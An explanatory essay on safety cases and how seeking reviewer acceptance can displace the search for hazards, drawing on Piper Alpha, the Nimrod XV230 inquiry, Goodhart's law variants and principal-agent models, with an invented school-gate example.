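# When passing review becomes the goal of a safety case

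## What is a safety case, and whom is it meant to convince?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and somebody else, often a regulator, usually has to accept it before the system may go into service. The method is well established in Britain's hazardous industries. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews its use in the automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway sectors. Kelly (2011), a safety researcher at the University of York, counts aero-engines, railway operations and software among the systems a safety case can cover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same method for the most capable AI models.

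Safety cases replaced an older arrangement in which the regulator wrote detailed technical rules and the company showed that it had followed them. Critics objected that a company could satisfy every rule without understanding its own risks, and that the rules lagged behind the technology. With a safety case, as Sujan and colleagues describe it, the regulator sets the goal and the company shows, in whatever way suits the system, that it has met that goal. This approach has a practical basis in what Kelly calls the knowledge imbalance, which is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. The imbalance is also awkward, because the people best placed to find a danger choose most of what the regulator reads about it.

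ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's online safety manual for equipment projects, repeats the ministry's influential definition of a safety case. Under that definition, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. "Compelling" and "comprehensible" describe an effect on a reader, and only "valid" concerns whether the argument is sound.

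### The parts of a safety case

In an invented example, a school wants an electric sliding gate at its car park entrance, which children also use on foot. The firm that installs the gate writes the safety case. The school's governors review it, and nobody may switch the gate on until they accept the case.

The top-level claim of the case is that the gate is safe enough for everyday use at this entrance, with children walking through it. The claim specifies a use and a setting because safety depends on both. The same gate would need a different case at a warehouse, where there are no young children.

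The argument comes next, and it is the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts. The installer argues that the gate is safe enough because they have listed the ways it could hurt somebody and taken a measure against each that makes the harm unlikely enough. This conclusion depends on the list being complete, which is much harder to show than that any single measure works.

Evidence supports the individual steps. To keep the gate from closing on a person, the installer has fitted a light beam across the gap, 60 centimetres above the ground, and the gate stops and reverses when anything breaks the beam. The evidence is a record of 50 test closures with a padded post in the gap, and the gate reversed in all of them.

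Assumptions are what the author takes as true without proving. One is that the caretaker will wipe the beam's lens every week. Another is that anyone standing in the gap will be tall enough to break the beam, though the installer may never have noticed making this assumption.

The hazard log is the running list of identified hazards, with the status of each and the measures taken against it. For the gate it might look like this:

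| Hazard | Measure | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closes on a person | Light beam at 60 cm | 50 test closures, 50 reversals | Closed |
| Gate runs off its track and falls | Steel end stop | Load test | Closed |
| Power cut shuts an ambulance out | Hand release | Caretaker opened the gate in under a minute | Closed |
| Fingers caught between gate and post | Rubber guard | None yet, guard on order | Open |

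"Closed" here means that the installer regards the matter as dealt with. The log holds only hazards that somebody has thought of.

Real cases have thousands of such items, so authors often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows it as a tree of boxes. The top-level claim is a "goal", "strategies" split it into smaller goals, and each branch ends in an item of evidence, called a "solution". Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) joins each claim to its evidence through a separate box for the argument, where the author explains why the evidence supports the claim. *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for air systems from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), uses the CAE pattern for its worked example.

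Buhl and colleagues divide the parts slightly differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, with assumptions falling under scope. They place the burden of proof on the author, so the reader should presume that the system is unsafe until the author has shown otherwise. They also insist that the argument be about outcomes. If an installer wrote only that the gate complied with the relevant standard and that competent staff had tested it, that would describe a product and a process. The installer would still need to give the governors a reason to think that no child will be hurt.

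### Who writes, who reviews and what acceptance permits

Acceptance is the reviewer's decision that the case is good enough for the system to proceed. For British offshore oil and gas platforms, the reviewer is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. The operator or owner of each installation prepares the case and submits it to HSE for acceptance, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*. Regulators in the industries that Sujan and colleagues studied can issue warnings and withhold or withdraw permission to operate. Independent safety assessors typically examine and challenge the argument as well. Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, so few other people can examine them, and the workforce or the public may see only that the case was accepted.

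The named author of a safety case does not always write it. Drilling Contractor's *Section by section*, a trade-press opinion piece, complains that rig owners hire an outside firm to produce the document, that most of the crew never learn of it, and that the rig manager keeps a copy on his shelf and regards it as his licence to drill. This is one writer's view, without figures to support it, but "licence to drill" fairly describes what an accepted case does for its owner.

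In defence, the decisions come in a series. ASEMS lists the scheduled milestones at which a project needs an up-to-date safety case report, the document that summarises the full case. The report is due with the business case, and again before ministry acceptance, user trials, production and entry into service. A project may pass a milestone with gaps in its safety information if it attaches "caveats", meaning limits on how people may use the equipment. ASEMS warns project teams not to rush this step because of pressure to reach the milestone, which suggests that teams do face such pressure.

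Payment can also depend on whether a safety case is accepted. Under ASEMS, a case must at least contain evidence that the contractor has met every safety requirement in the contract. A customer who finds that evidence inadequate may have grounds to refuse delivery and withhold payment. For AI models, Buhl and colleagues focus on the decision to release. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the model may be released to users. The same body may review the case and make the decision.

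### The company first, the regulator second

The order of purposes comes from the inquiry that brought safety cases to the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first of his 106 recommendations was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The government made the regulations in November 1992, and according to HSE, they took effect on 31 May 1993.

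Cullen meant the safety case to convince the company first. In his paragraph 17.35, which Wendes (1992) quotes in full in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, he says that every company should carry out a formal safety assessment, a systematic study of its major hazards, "to assure itself that its operations are safe". He continues, "Only secondarily is it a matter of demonstrating this to the regulatory body." He still thought the demonstration mattered, because the workforce and the public had a right to expect it and it gave the regulator a sound basis for control. But the company was to demonstrate something it had already found out for itself. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, credits Cullen with the view that a safety case should be an aid to thinking and never an end in itself.

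So the case has two readers, the company and the regulator, and they want different things from it. A company that writes for itself wants to learn about the hazard it has missed, because it can still change the design or the way people use the system. But if it is writing to get the regulator's permission, a newly discovered hazard is a setback that adds another open line to the log, another question and perhaps a delay.

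Cullen's recommendations made the company the primary reader of the safety case but gave the regulator, the secondary reader, the power to keep a platform idle. The minister's summary of them in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, includes the proposal that no new installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case. A company that failed to convince itself would face no immediate consequence, but it could not start production without convincing the regulator.

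Wendes worked in the BP team that had to prepare cases for 28 offshore installations, most of them already in operation, and he wrote while the regulations were still in draft. He says Cullen's order of priorities "has been difficult to keep". BP had planned to rely mainly on engineering judgement and on models of fires and explosions, and to calculate accident probabilities only where those left a question open. The team pieced together the regulator's developing position from meetings, but the consultative document published in February 1992 called for far more calculation than BP had expected. The company had "very little option" but to run full quantified risk assessments to meet the document's specific criteria, with four consultants working in parallel. Wendes found it hard to stop the cases turning into large quantities of probability figures from which nobody could easily learn the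 main points.

The same paper also reports that awareness of major hazards rose across the company and that the studies were beginning to inform decisions about which improvements to make. BP was learning about its platforms while satisfying the regulator, but the regulator's expectations increasingly determined BP's method. This is one employee's account, written partway through the work, but it deserves some weight because Wendes supported the policy and had no reason to disparage it.

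Ten years later Cullen met the problem again in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that he heard evidence that railway safety cases tended to be compliance-driven. Operators wrote them chiefly to meet the regulations, and much less as working documents for improving their controls. Current guidance still emphasises the outside reader. ASEMS gives four purposes for a safety case: to document, to demonstrate, to describe, and to hold the evidence submitted for approval. Finding unknown hazards is not among them, although the manual says elsewhere that the case should influence the design from the concept stage onwards.

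### Acceptance as a proxy

A proxy is something that people measure or reward in place of the thing they want. Goodhart's law, the best-known observation about proxies, says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the original remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central bankers had tried to use statistical regularities in the behaviour of money to guide policy, and Goodhart observed that such regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor.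 For example, test scores become a worse sign of learning when schools teach to the test. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

Carried over to safety cases, this gives the thesis under examination: acceptance is a proxy for safety, and authors are rewarded for acceptance.

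Goodhart and Campbell wrote about numbers, so their arguments do not exactly fit the acceptance of a safety case, which is a judgement. A reviewer who suspects that an author is writing to please can ask a question the author did not expect. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer can find out independently, which the knowledge imbalance limits.

The installer of the school gate could spend an afternoon running another 450 test closures with the padded post, attaching the certificates and rewriting the summary. The governors would find the case more convincing, but nobody would learn anything new about the gate. If he instead stood at the entrance at half past three, when the children come out, he might see a small boy crouch in the gap to pick up a ball, well below the beam. That would give him insight, meaning new knowledge about how the system could cause harm that could change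 its design, its use or the decision. He would also have to reopen a line in the hazard log that he had marked as closed, a week before the governors meet.

The thesis can hold even if the installer is honest and believes every word of his case. If reviewers pass tidy cases quickly and send untidy ones back, conscientious authors will learn to write tidy ones. BP's engineers changed their methods under the influence of a regulator whose aims they shared.

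The thesis is consistent with some safety cases working. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod whose safety case had missed the fatal hazard, still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but note that there is little empirical evidence either way. Acceptance can be a good proxy for safety when the reviewer knows the relevant facts. A governor who has watched the children at the gate will ask what happens below 60 centimetres, and the installer will have to fit a lower beam to get his case accepted.

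## What happened when the Nimrod safety case was written to be signed off?

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft was only eighteen months old, and every organisation responsible for checking it had signed it off. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, covers how the safety case was written and accepted in several chapters.

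### The fire and its cause

Haddon-Cave described the loss of XV230 in a 2013 speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary). Within 90 seconds of the aircraft finishing refuelling from a tanker, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and, almost simultaneously, a smoke warning from another bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier crew saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. Nobody on board could have put the fire out because it started in a part of the lower fuselage they could not reach.

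Enemy forces near the crash site forced investigators to cut their work short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and the recording equipment. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, which gives the board's main conclusions. The board concluded that fuel had collected in a "dry bay", a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks, and ignited on a duct that carried hot air through the bay. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave said the pipes were at 400 degrees.

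The inquiry thought that the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it probably escaped through a relief valve just forward of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, and re-entered through joints and seals. The valve and the duct both worked as designed. It is therefore at least as likely as not that no part of XV230 had failed and that a mechanic checking each component would have found nothing wrong. Seeing the danger required looking at the valve, the duct and the bay together.

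That danger had built up in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the hot-air system to feed an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have exposed these flaws and prevented the loss.

### Four years of work

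Work on the Nimrod's safety case began before regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. According to the inquiry figures quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team was the customer and was responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy. It hired BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, for the first two phases and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. So the project team first reviewed BAE's work, then finished writing a case that it had already approved in part.

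Much of what the case contained about the dry bay was wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists the errors:

- According to the case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the area. There was no such system there.
- The case described the hot duct as in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- The case relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of what remained was in poor condition.
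- The case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The RAF had recorded about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight.

The safety case also overlooked the relief valve, although the RAF already knew from experience that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and get back into the aircraft.

According to Haddon-Cave, nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. A Nimrod crew could easily have corrected the entry about the duct, and a maintenance engineer would have recognised the leak rate as implausible.

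### The handover and the signatures

When BAE Systems finished its two phases, 40% of the hazards in the log were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had settled how serious they were. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

An unfinished hazard log can still be honest if it marks unresolved hazards as "Open". But the inquiry found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and ready for signature, and deliberately kept from the customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. These findings appear in the summary that Parallel Project Training reprints. Haddon-Cave later described the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

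The gaps were still visible in BAE's reports, and anyone who worked through the reports could have counted the open hazards. The misleading impression could last only if the reviewers did not read them thoroughly.

QinetiQ had never clarified what its role as adviser involved. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting, where its representatives asked no searching questions, and then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* identifies QinetiQ's task manager, Martyn Mahy, as having given or approved the sign-offs.

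The project team did little better. Wing Commander Michael Eagles, head of air vehicle under the team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, was supposed to manage the safety case. He handed the whole project to a civilian safety manager, Frank Walsh, who had too little experience to run it. The team signed off the case without reading the reports carefully, following its own safety management plan, or properly appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the ministry's monitoring of the contract was the "antonym of intelligent".

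The team had another chance in the third phase, when somebody had to decide what to do about the hazards that BAE had left over. The Independent reports that Walsh assessed hazards himself, in a manner the inquiry called "slapdash". When he realised that he had overlooked important matters, he covered up the mistakes and did not tell his superiors. The team classed H73, the fatal hazard, as "Tolerable", a rating that gave nobody a reason to look at it again.

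The RAF also had a warning from one of its own aircraft. In November 2004, about four months before work on the case ended, the extra section of hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The inquiry thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### What a signature was worth, and what a finding would have cost

BAE Systems needed its customer's signature to complete its contract. There is better evidence that reputation was a motive than that money was. The inquiry's executive summary contains no finding that payment depended on the sign-off. But according to findings quoted in The Independent, Chris Lowe, BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, hoped the project would raise his own standing and bring the company new business. In Haddon-Cave's words, what mattered was "producing an impressive-looking set of reports on time".

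To hand over the safety case honestly, BAE would have had to tell a customer from whom it wanted more work that a large part of the analysis was missing, and then do the analysis late. A proper study of hazard H73 would have been even more awkward, because BAE's predecessor companies had made the design flaws it would have exposed.

Once the safety case was accepted, the project team could cross a four-year task off a very long list. Baber also seems to have valued the case as an achievement. The inquiry thought he was more interested in "trumpeting" it as the first such review of an old aircraft than in whether its contents were correct. Finding a real hazard would probably have meant modifying the aircraft or restricting how crews flew and refuelled them, at a time when commanders wanted Nimrods over both Afghanistan and Iraq and the replacement aircraft was running late.

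QinetiQ's motive is less clear. It finished its task and avoided a quarrel by signing. Objecting would have meant first reading the reports, then delaying a project its customer wanted to close. The inquiry called its approach "lax and compliant", which describes a habit of going along with others but doesn't identify a particular reward.

Nobody at the handover stood to gain from finding that the work was unfinished. The aircrew would have benefited, but they had no part in the process.

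### Replies and objections

BAE Systems apologised. In the text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes and accepted full responsibility for them. This did not amount to admitting the inquiry's gravest charge, that BAE had deliberately misled its customer, since a company can fail to follow its procedures without intending to deceive. BAE also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as the Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the ministry's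 mistakes.

BAE had a point about the physical evidence, most of which had gone, and the coroner at the inquest preferred a different fuel source from the one Haddon-Cave thought most likely. But accident investigators from the British government and the United States Air Force both confirmed the board's main conclusions, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct had ignited the fuel, however the fuel had reached it. The dispute about the source therefore does little to justify the handling of H73. Army Technology reported that Baber conceded at the inquest that there were mistakes in the hazard assessment, which could have exposed the fault. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe.

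The most sustained published criticism comes from a campaigner's website, which objects to Haddon-Cave's choice of whom to blame. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the decline in airworthiness to an RAF supply policy of 1987, issued in January 1988, and accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring audits and reports that showed this. It argues that by dating the decline from 1998, he condemned the officers who inherited the problem and spared those who had caused it. The critic adds that Baber should have inherited a continuously maintained safety case, but found none and commissioned one, which was more than his predecessors had done. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, complains that the people named had no right of reply.

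These are one critic's claims, but the inquiry's evidence gives some support to the first. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the report's thirteenth chapter, quotes a July 1998 RAF review of the Nimrod fleet that found low manning and declining experience. The review endorsed similar findings from flight safety visits over the previous two years, so the trouble had started before 1998. The complaint about the right of reply is harder to judge. The inquiry interviewed Baber, and it considered and rejected Lowe's claim that he had kept only a general eye on the project. So at least these two men gave their accounts before publication, but that doesn't show whether they could answer the finished criticisms. Even if the critic is right on every point, that would shift blame within the ministry without changing the account of BAE's handover.

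### Was acceptance the cause?

One explanation of these events, based on Goodhart's law, is that BAE focused on getting the signature because that was what counted, and the search for hazards suffered. There are at least three others, and Haddon-Cave gave weight to all of them.

He placed most emphasis on the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". It had flown for more than thirty years, so the people compiling the case thought they were writing down something they already knew. The belief persisted despite three earlier losses mentioned by the Military Aviation Authority, none of which had involved fuel on the hot duct. One aircraft hit a flock of birds, one stalled too low to recover, and the crew of another ditched it in the sea after a fire they could not put out. The belief is enough to explain why nobody searched very hard for hazards. It also explains much of the reviewers' conduct,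 since people rarely read a long report closely when they are sure of its conclusion.

Incompetence accounts for many of the factual errors, since no one gains much by inventing a fire suppression system that any engineer could go and look for. Every listed error made the dry bay look safer than it was, but this is weak evidence that the errors were made to get the customer's signature. Careless mistakes ought to exaggerate some dangers too, but the manual picks out errors that bore on the accident, so mistakes of that kind would not be listed. People who already believed the aircraft was safe would also have leaned towards the comfortable answer without thinking about the signature.

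After the government's 1998 defence review, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. The chapter on *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* reports that colleagues called Baber's job "awesome". Baber told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures went some way towards explaining, without excusing, the failures of Baber and Eagles. A former senior RAF officer told him that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget. If so, the project team was treating savings as its own proxy goal, and the safety case was a distraction from it. That would fit a team that signs without reading, but it fits BAE Systems less well, because the company was the paid contractor and did not have to meet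 the savings target.

None of these three explanations accounts for BAE's failure to mention the open hazards at the handover. If the company had simply believed the aircraft was safe, it could have mentioned them as a formality. Incompetent engineers might have lost count of them, but the inquiry found that BAE's managers knew the work was incomplete and concealed how much remained. According to The Independent, the inquiry criticised three of them: Lowe was willing to "draw a veil" over the gaps, Richard Oldfield was not open about them, and Eric Prince was prepared to see the customer misled. The managers' conduct makes sense if they wanted the signature and expected the truth to delay it. This is an inference about intent by a single inquiry that had no statutory powers, and BAE did not concede it in its apology.

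Walsh's conduct in the third phase looks similar, but he may not have been trying to get the safety case accepted. He hid his own oversights from his superiors, and fear of blame would be enough to explain that. QinetiQ signed reports it had not read, so its acceptance meant little, but this doesn't show that it wanted anything more than to be finished.

The belief that the Nimrod was already safe also made it easier to focus on getting a signature. Haddon-Cave thought that the quality of the reports mattered less to Lowe because Lowe, like most of the others, held this belief. Managers who regard a safety case as paperwork don't expect a hidden gap to kill anyone, so they have less reason to speak up and can hide the gap with an easy conscience.

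Even candour at the handover might not have saved XV230. After BAE's presentation was over, the project team did eventually have to rate H73 as a hazard that was still unresolved, and it chose "Tolerable". The people who made that decision were overstretched, short of expertise and sure that the aircraft was safe.

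## When does acceptance stop tracking safety?

The Nimrod failures had too many causes to show how much harm comes from seeking approval alone. One can isolate that effect in a theoretical model by assuming an honest author with enough time and a careful reviewer, then working out whether the reward for acceptance still pulls the case away from safety. Economists and AI researchers have built several relevant models, and some of their results favour the reviewer.

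### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Its set-up closely resembles a safety review. A regulator cares about a goal, G, but doesn't fully know it, so they measure a proxy, M, and permit whatever scores at least a threshold, c. In a safety review, G is how safe the system is, M is how convincing the reviewer finds the case, and c is the standard for acceptance. The safety-case examples below are invented.

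Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simplest version, M equals G plus a random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for errors that raise it. Suppose a local authority scores the safety cases for forty school gates out of 100, with an average of 60, and suppose that real differences in safety and errors in scoring contribute equally to the spread, each following a bell curve. If a gate's case scores 80, its actual safety then merits only 70 on average, and the other ten points come from luck, such as tests that happened to go well or a lenient reviewer. The authority still does better by choosing high scorers, but it should expect them to be less safe than their scores indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

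How much the authority loses depends on how often very large errors occur. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical post on the forum LessWrong, selecting harder on a noisy score keeps improving real quality if large errors are as rare as they are under a bell curve. But if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are fairly common, and huge differences in real quality are much rarer, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and in the limit selection gains nothing. Safety cases can contain huge errors, such as the Nimrod's nonexistent fire suppression system. However, the result applies only to very strong selection, and a reviewer who accepts most of the cases she receives is selecting only weakly. It also requires errors to be independent of quality, which is often false because complicated proposals are harder to evaluate.

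Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose an installer of school gates calculates the yearly chance that a component failure injures someone. His calculation leaves out wiring mistakes, which add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of injury. When the calculated figure is 1 in 1,000, the omission hardly matters, because the true chance is only 1% higher. Schools then start to prefer the gates with the lowest figures, and installers buy better components until the calculated figure is 1 in 10 million. The true chance is now about a hundred times the calculated one, and improving the components further would barely reduce it.

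In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between a feature of the safety case and the safety of the system. Suppose a regulator notices that cases with an argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation tend to describe safe systems. The diagram is a useful sign because careful authors like diagrams and also build safer systems. If the regulator then makes the diagram compulsory, careless authors draw one too, and the regulator can no longer use it to identify the careful ones.

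Adversarial failure needs a second party who has different goals and knows what the regulator will measure. An installer who learns that the governors always ask about the padded-post test can put the post where the light beam will catch it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had different goals from agents who began pursuing the measure because the regulator rewarded it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A permit that depends on acceptance is this kind of reward.

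Only adversarial failure requires someone to pursue their own purpose. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, treats the other three kinds (regressional, extremal and causal) as mistakes. He thinks limits on how hard people optimise, together with outside checks, can contain the regressional and extremal kinds. He expects causal mistakes to be harder to avoid through caution, because people often misjudge what causes what and may discover the damage only after a long delay.

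Adversarial failure doesn't require dishonesty either. The installer may put the post at a convenient height because the governors have always been happy with that test, and he may never have thought about crouching children. If the inquiry was right, BAE deliberately concealed open hazards at the Nimrod handover. But we can't tell whether anyone meant to mislead just from learning that an accepted system is less safe than its case claimed.

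### How an author divides 100 hours

An honest author still has to decide how to divide their time between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested. Both can happen, because rewarding one task increases effort on it and draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, to improve her own rating, raised pupils' scores by giving them the answers to a state test.

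Their starkest result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing to her. Both draw on the same supply of effort. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and on a fixed fee he will divide that work however the homeowner likes. But if she offers a bonus for punctuality, each hour he spends on detail costs him part of the bonus, and in the model he stops attending to detail altogether. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

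In a safety case, presentation is like punctuality, and the search for hazards is like attention to detail. A reviewer can easily check whether a case is complete, consistent and clearly argued, but will find it much harder to tell how thoroughly the author looked for hazards, since a short list could come from a safe system or from a brief search.

In a simple model, an author has 100 hours to divide between hazard search, h, and presentation, s. The safety gained is √h, so each extra hour of search adds less than the one before. The acceptance score is √h + 2√s, so the reviewer credits hazard search but gives presentation twice the weight.

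| Hours on hazard search | Hours on presentation | Safety gained | Acceptance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 98 | 1.4 | 21.2 |

The author's score is highest when an extra hour of search would raise it as much as an extra hour of presentation. This happens when 1/(2√h) equals 1/√s, so s is four times h, and the author spends 20 hours on search and 80 on presentation. Compared with an even split, this raises the score by about 5% and lowers the safety gained by about 37%. If several authors compete for one contract, that small advantage in score may be enough to decide who gets it.

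The bottom row of the table is more troubling for the reviewer. An author who spends 2 hours looking for hazards gets the same score as one who spends 50, but gains only a fifth as much safety. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell them apart, and if a score of 21 is enough to pass, both authors pass.

The percentages depend on the square roots and the weight of 2, both invented. The shift of hours away from hazard search is more robust. If the reviewer gives presentation a weight of w, the author's best choice is to spend 100/(1 + w²) hours on search. That is 50 hours if the reviewer weighs the two equally, and 80 if she gives presentation half as much weight. The author spends all 100 hours on search only if presentation has no weight.

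In one respect the example is too gloomy, because it treats presentation as useless for safety. Writing an argument out clearly can expose a gap in it, and a crew can use a clear document better than a muddled one. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for tasks that help each other in this way. Leaving aside a divisor that reflects risk, the best reward for the measured task in their model is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

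where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets costlier as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, sometimes to zero or below. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward does good. The BP engineers who learned about their platforms while preparing cases for the regulator may have been in this happier position, at least for part of their work.

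The example is also too optimistic in assuming that searching for more hazards always raises the acceptance score. In practice, finding a new hazard can delay the decision. If a reviewer marks a case down for each hazard the author finds, an author who cares only about acceptance will stop looking, like the contractor who stopped attending to detail.

A regulator cannot copy the homeowner by paying a fixed fee, because the reward for passing a safety review is permission to operate. If the regulator granted that permission regardless of what the safety case contained, there would effectively be no review.

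### One pass out of ten tries

An author can also mislead a reviewer with genuine evidence that the reviewer could have checked. Suppose an unsafe system passes a test 10% of the time. If the author runs the test once and reports the result, one unsafe system in ten gets through. But if he runs the test ten times independently and reports only a pass, the chance that an unsafe system passes at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

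The value of that certificate depends on how many tries produced it. Suppose that 70% of the systems submitted for review are safe, and that a safe system passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If a system passes in a single try, the probability that it is safe is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If the author made ten independent tries and had at least one pass, the probability is only about 78%, because almost all safe systems and most unsafe ones would pass at least once in ten tries. A reviewer who assumes the certificate came from one try when it came from ten will be much too confident.

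The 65% figure holds only if the tries are independent, and in many tests they are not. If the installer of the school gate repeated the padded-post test ten times without changing anything, he would probably get the same result each time. He could instead vary the height of the post, the assumptions in a risk calculation or the definition of a failure. But these variations usually share some weaknesses, so an unsafe system would have less than a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten.

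The author can be selective without realizing it. An engineer who gets an alarming figure will naturally look for a mistake in the calculation, and he may find a real one. But if he checks alarming figures more thoroughly than reassuring ones, the mistakes he misses will mostly be those that make the system look safe.

### How a sceptical reviewer can fight back

In these examples, the reviewer takes the evidence at face value. A reviewer who expects the author to be selective can protect herself by assuming that any evidence left out is unfavorable.

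Suppose the governors know that the installer ran ten tests on the gate. He can prove how many it passed by showing certificates, which he cannot forge, or he can say nothing. If the gate passed all ten, he will say so, so if he says nothing, the governors can conclude that it passed nine at most. An installer with nine passes will then speak up too, so that they don't confuse his gate with worse ones, and silence will mean eight at most. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only an installer with no passes has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling.

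Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when a decision-maker can rely on verifiable information from people who want to influence her. They find that competition between rival parties, conventionally thought necessary so that each would reveal what the others left out, may be unnecessary if she is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts are relevant and understands what the parties want. Without that sophistication and knowledge, competition is not generally enough to bring everything out, although it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

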